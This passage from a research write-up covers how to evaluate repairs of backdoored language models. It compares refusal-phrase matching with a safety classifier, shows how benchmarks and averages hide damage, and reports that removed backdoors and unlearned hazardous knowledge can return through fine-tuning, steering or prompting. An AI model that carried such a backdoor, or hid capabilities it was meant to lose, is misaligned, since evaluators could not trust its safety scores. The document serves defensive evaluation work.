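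The stricter measure has the opposite fault, because it counts a wrong answer as a success for the backdoor even when the repair caused the error by damaging the model. Evaluations therefore need to count refusals and wrong answers separately.

### Refusing and being safe

When a backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, the equivalent shortcut is to search its answers for refusal phrases. Lee and colleagues compared this shortcut with the safety classifier Llama Guard on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. Their program searched the first 400 characters of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot", and Llama Guard classified the answer as safe or unsafe.

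The two measures disagreed on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe although they contained no refusal phrase, and 736 unsafe although they did contain one. In one typical case, an attacked Llama model answered a request to teach people cyberbullying with "No, it's best to be respectful and kind when interacting with others online." This reply gives an attacker nothing useful, but it contains none of the listed refusal phrases.

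Refusal rates and unsafe-answer rates can give very different estimates of how much safety behaviour a model has lost. After an attack that trained only the top four layers of Qwen2.5-14B, the model refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests but gave unsafe answers to at most 2%. Repairing this model could therefore produce a large recovery in the refusal rate with little or no change in the unsafe-answer rate.

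Phrase matching can also score a broken model as safe, because a model stuck repeating an apology matches the list of refusal phrases every time. Lee and colleagues found 1,273 such degenerate answers among 28,417 apparent refusals, and 90% of the degenerate answers came from one control in which steering had damaged the model. SafeSeek's collapsed model similarly had an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score.

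The choice of harmful requests also matters. The table shows the percentage of requests refused in Lee and colleagues' tests of removing the two strongest directions of an update, averaged over 12 runs on three models.

| Test set | Original model | After the attack | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 95.5 | 1.0 | 94.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 88.2 | 0.3 | 81.3 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 93.8 | 0.3 | 81.8 |
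| XSTest (harmless) | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The repair looks almost complete on AdvBench, which many repair studies use, but on StrongREJECT the repaired models' refusal rate was still 12 points lower than that of the original models.

### What general benchmarks miss

Researchers usually check for side effects with general benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that such tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which pushes a model's internal state in a fixed direction as it runs. A direction taken from a published backdoor probe did no better than random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

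Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage because they often require only one token per answer. A written answer may require hundreds, each depending on the ones before. Suppose an edit gives every token a 1% chance of derailing the text. A one-token answer would then have a 99% chance of staying on track, compared with about 5% for a 300-token answer (0.99³⁰⁰). Steering doesn't edit weights, but an edited neuron also acts on every token, so multiple-choice tests probably miss the same kind of damage from neuron-level repair.

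Some benchmarks also miss changes that others show. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares poisoned models with controls that had only clean fine-tuning. Their accuracy was nearly the same on three tests of common sense and science, but on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points.

Averages can hide damage even when the right test is in the set. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, showed this for image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes. For each class they computed the accuracy lost in the repair:

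loss = accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair (or zero if accuracy rose)

With 100 classes of equal size, a 52-point drop in one class's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points, and gains in other classes can cancel that. Song and colleagues found both effects in repaired models they had selected by the usual criteria, low attack success and high overall accuracy, before looking at individual classes. One repair reduced attack success to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy in the worst-hit class fell by 24 to 26 points. Another repair, which prunes neurons, lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points and accuracy in one class by 52 points.

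Some of the smaller losses may be noise, because the dataset in these two examples has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 classes will look bad partly by chance. But a 52-point loss is far too large to be noise. It occurred in the attacker's target class, to which the backdoor assigned every triggered image. Pruning the backdoor evidently damaged the model's ability to recognise genuine images of that class.

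Something similar could happen in a language model if removing a backdoor that causes refusals also weakened proper refusals. NEEDLE tries to avoid this conflict. Checking only the attacker's target would not be enough, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the most damaged, and different repairs mostly damaged different classes. Nobody has run the same analysis on repaired language models. The natural equivalent would be to score each subject, language and type of task separately.

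### Whether the harm is gone or only hidden

Some of the best evidence that a model can score well and still retain a behaviour it was supposed to lose comes from work on unlearning hazardous knowledge. Unlearning is a different task from backdoor repair, but both raise the question of whether a behaviour that no longer appears is still in the weights.

Shone and Dunlap tested public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. According to 新智元, some scored close to 25% on 1,987 four-option questions, about what guessing would score. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the option letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

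The training had hidden the answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's computation. In others, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers but then be suppressed near the end. In those late layers, the training had raised the activity of neurons that fire on all kinds of text to 3 to 50 times its earlier level, or hundreds of times with one method. This helps explain how resetting a few dozen neurons could bring suppressed answers back in several models.

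But a reset copies values from the original model, so it could in principle copy the knowledge too. *Representational Inertia* (2026) raises this objection to its own experiments, in which inserting the original model's activations into an unlearned one restored the missing knowledge. A direction computed from the unlearned model alone recovered part of that knowledge, so at least some had survived. The objection is weaker for Shone and Dunlap's result. Deleting a single fact usually meant removing 44 to 273 neurons, so resetting a few dozen is unlikely to have copied back the answers to many questions. Their comparison of answer probabilities also uses nothing from the original model.

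Other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge without changing individual neurons. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but did worse when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The highest recovery rate was 84.3%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering vectors computed from English text alone also recovered some forgotten material in other languages.

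Further training can also bring back knowledge that unlearning removed. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others that could not be deduced from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, 新智元 reports. An attacker may not need the deleted facts at all. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored the knowledge.

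Research on backdoors supports the same conclusion. Song and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Min and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, in which backdoors with low attack success after a repair returned quickly or remained dormant and could be reactivated. Evaluators should therefore train a repaired language model further and retest it before calling its backdoor removed.

### A minimum test set for a repaired model

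Five tests would cover most of these gaps. Each should include the damaged model and, if the defender has it, the original for comparison.

| Test | What to count | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with the trigger | Refusals, unsafe answers and unusable answers, separately | A backdoor that still works |
| The same requests without the trigger | The same three counts | Weak ordinary refusal |
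| Harmless requests, with and without the trigger | Refusals and good answers | Over-refusal, or a refusal backdoor that survives in new words |
| Written tasks, including the skill the fine-tuning taught | Quality of whole answers, for each type of task | Damage that multiple choice or an average hides |
| Further fine-tuning, followed by the first three tests again | Examples needed before the unwanted behaviour returns | Behaviour that the repair only hid |

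The harmful requests should come from at least two collections, and those containing a trigger should include altered versions of it in several positions. Even if a model gives no unsafe answers to *n* requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is 3% for 100 requests and 1% for 300. The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, since every automatic scorer described here makes systematic mistakes.

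A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run the first test properly. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some methods could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The defender can test with strings found by a search instead, but a good result with them is weaker evidence than one with the real trigger. The first test isn't needed if the poisoned fine-tuning didn't install a backdoor.

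The fifth test needs two versions. One trains the model on ordinary harmless data, as a future customer might, and the other trains it on a few of the attacker's examples. The second version also needs a clean model trained in the same way for comparison, as in Fu and Gao's test, because any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. The fifth test doesn't replace Lee and colleagues' five checks, which also call for an attacker who knows about the repair.
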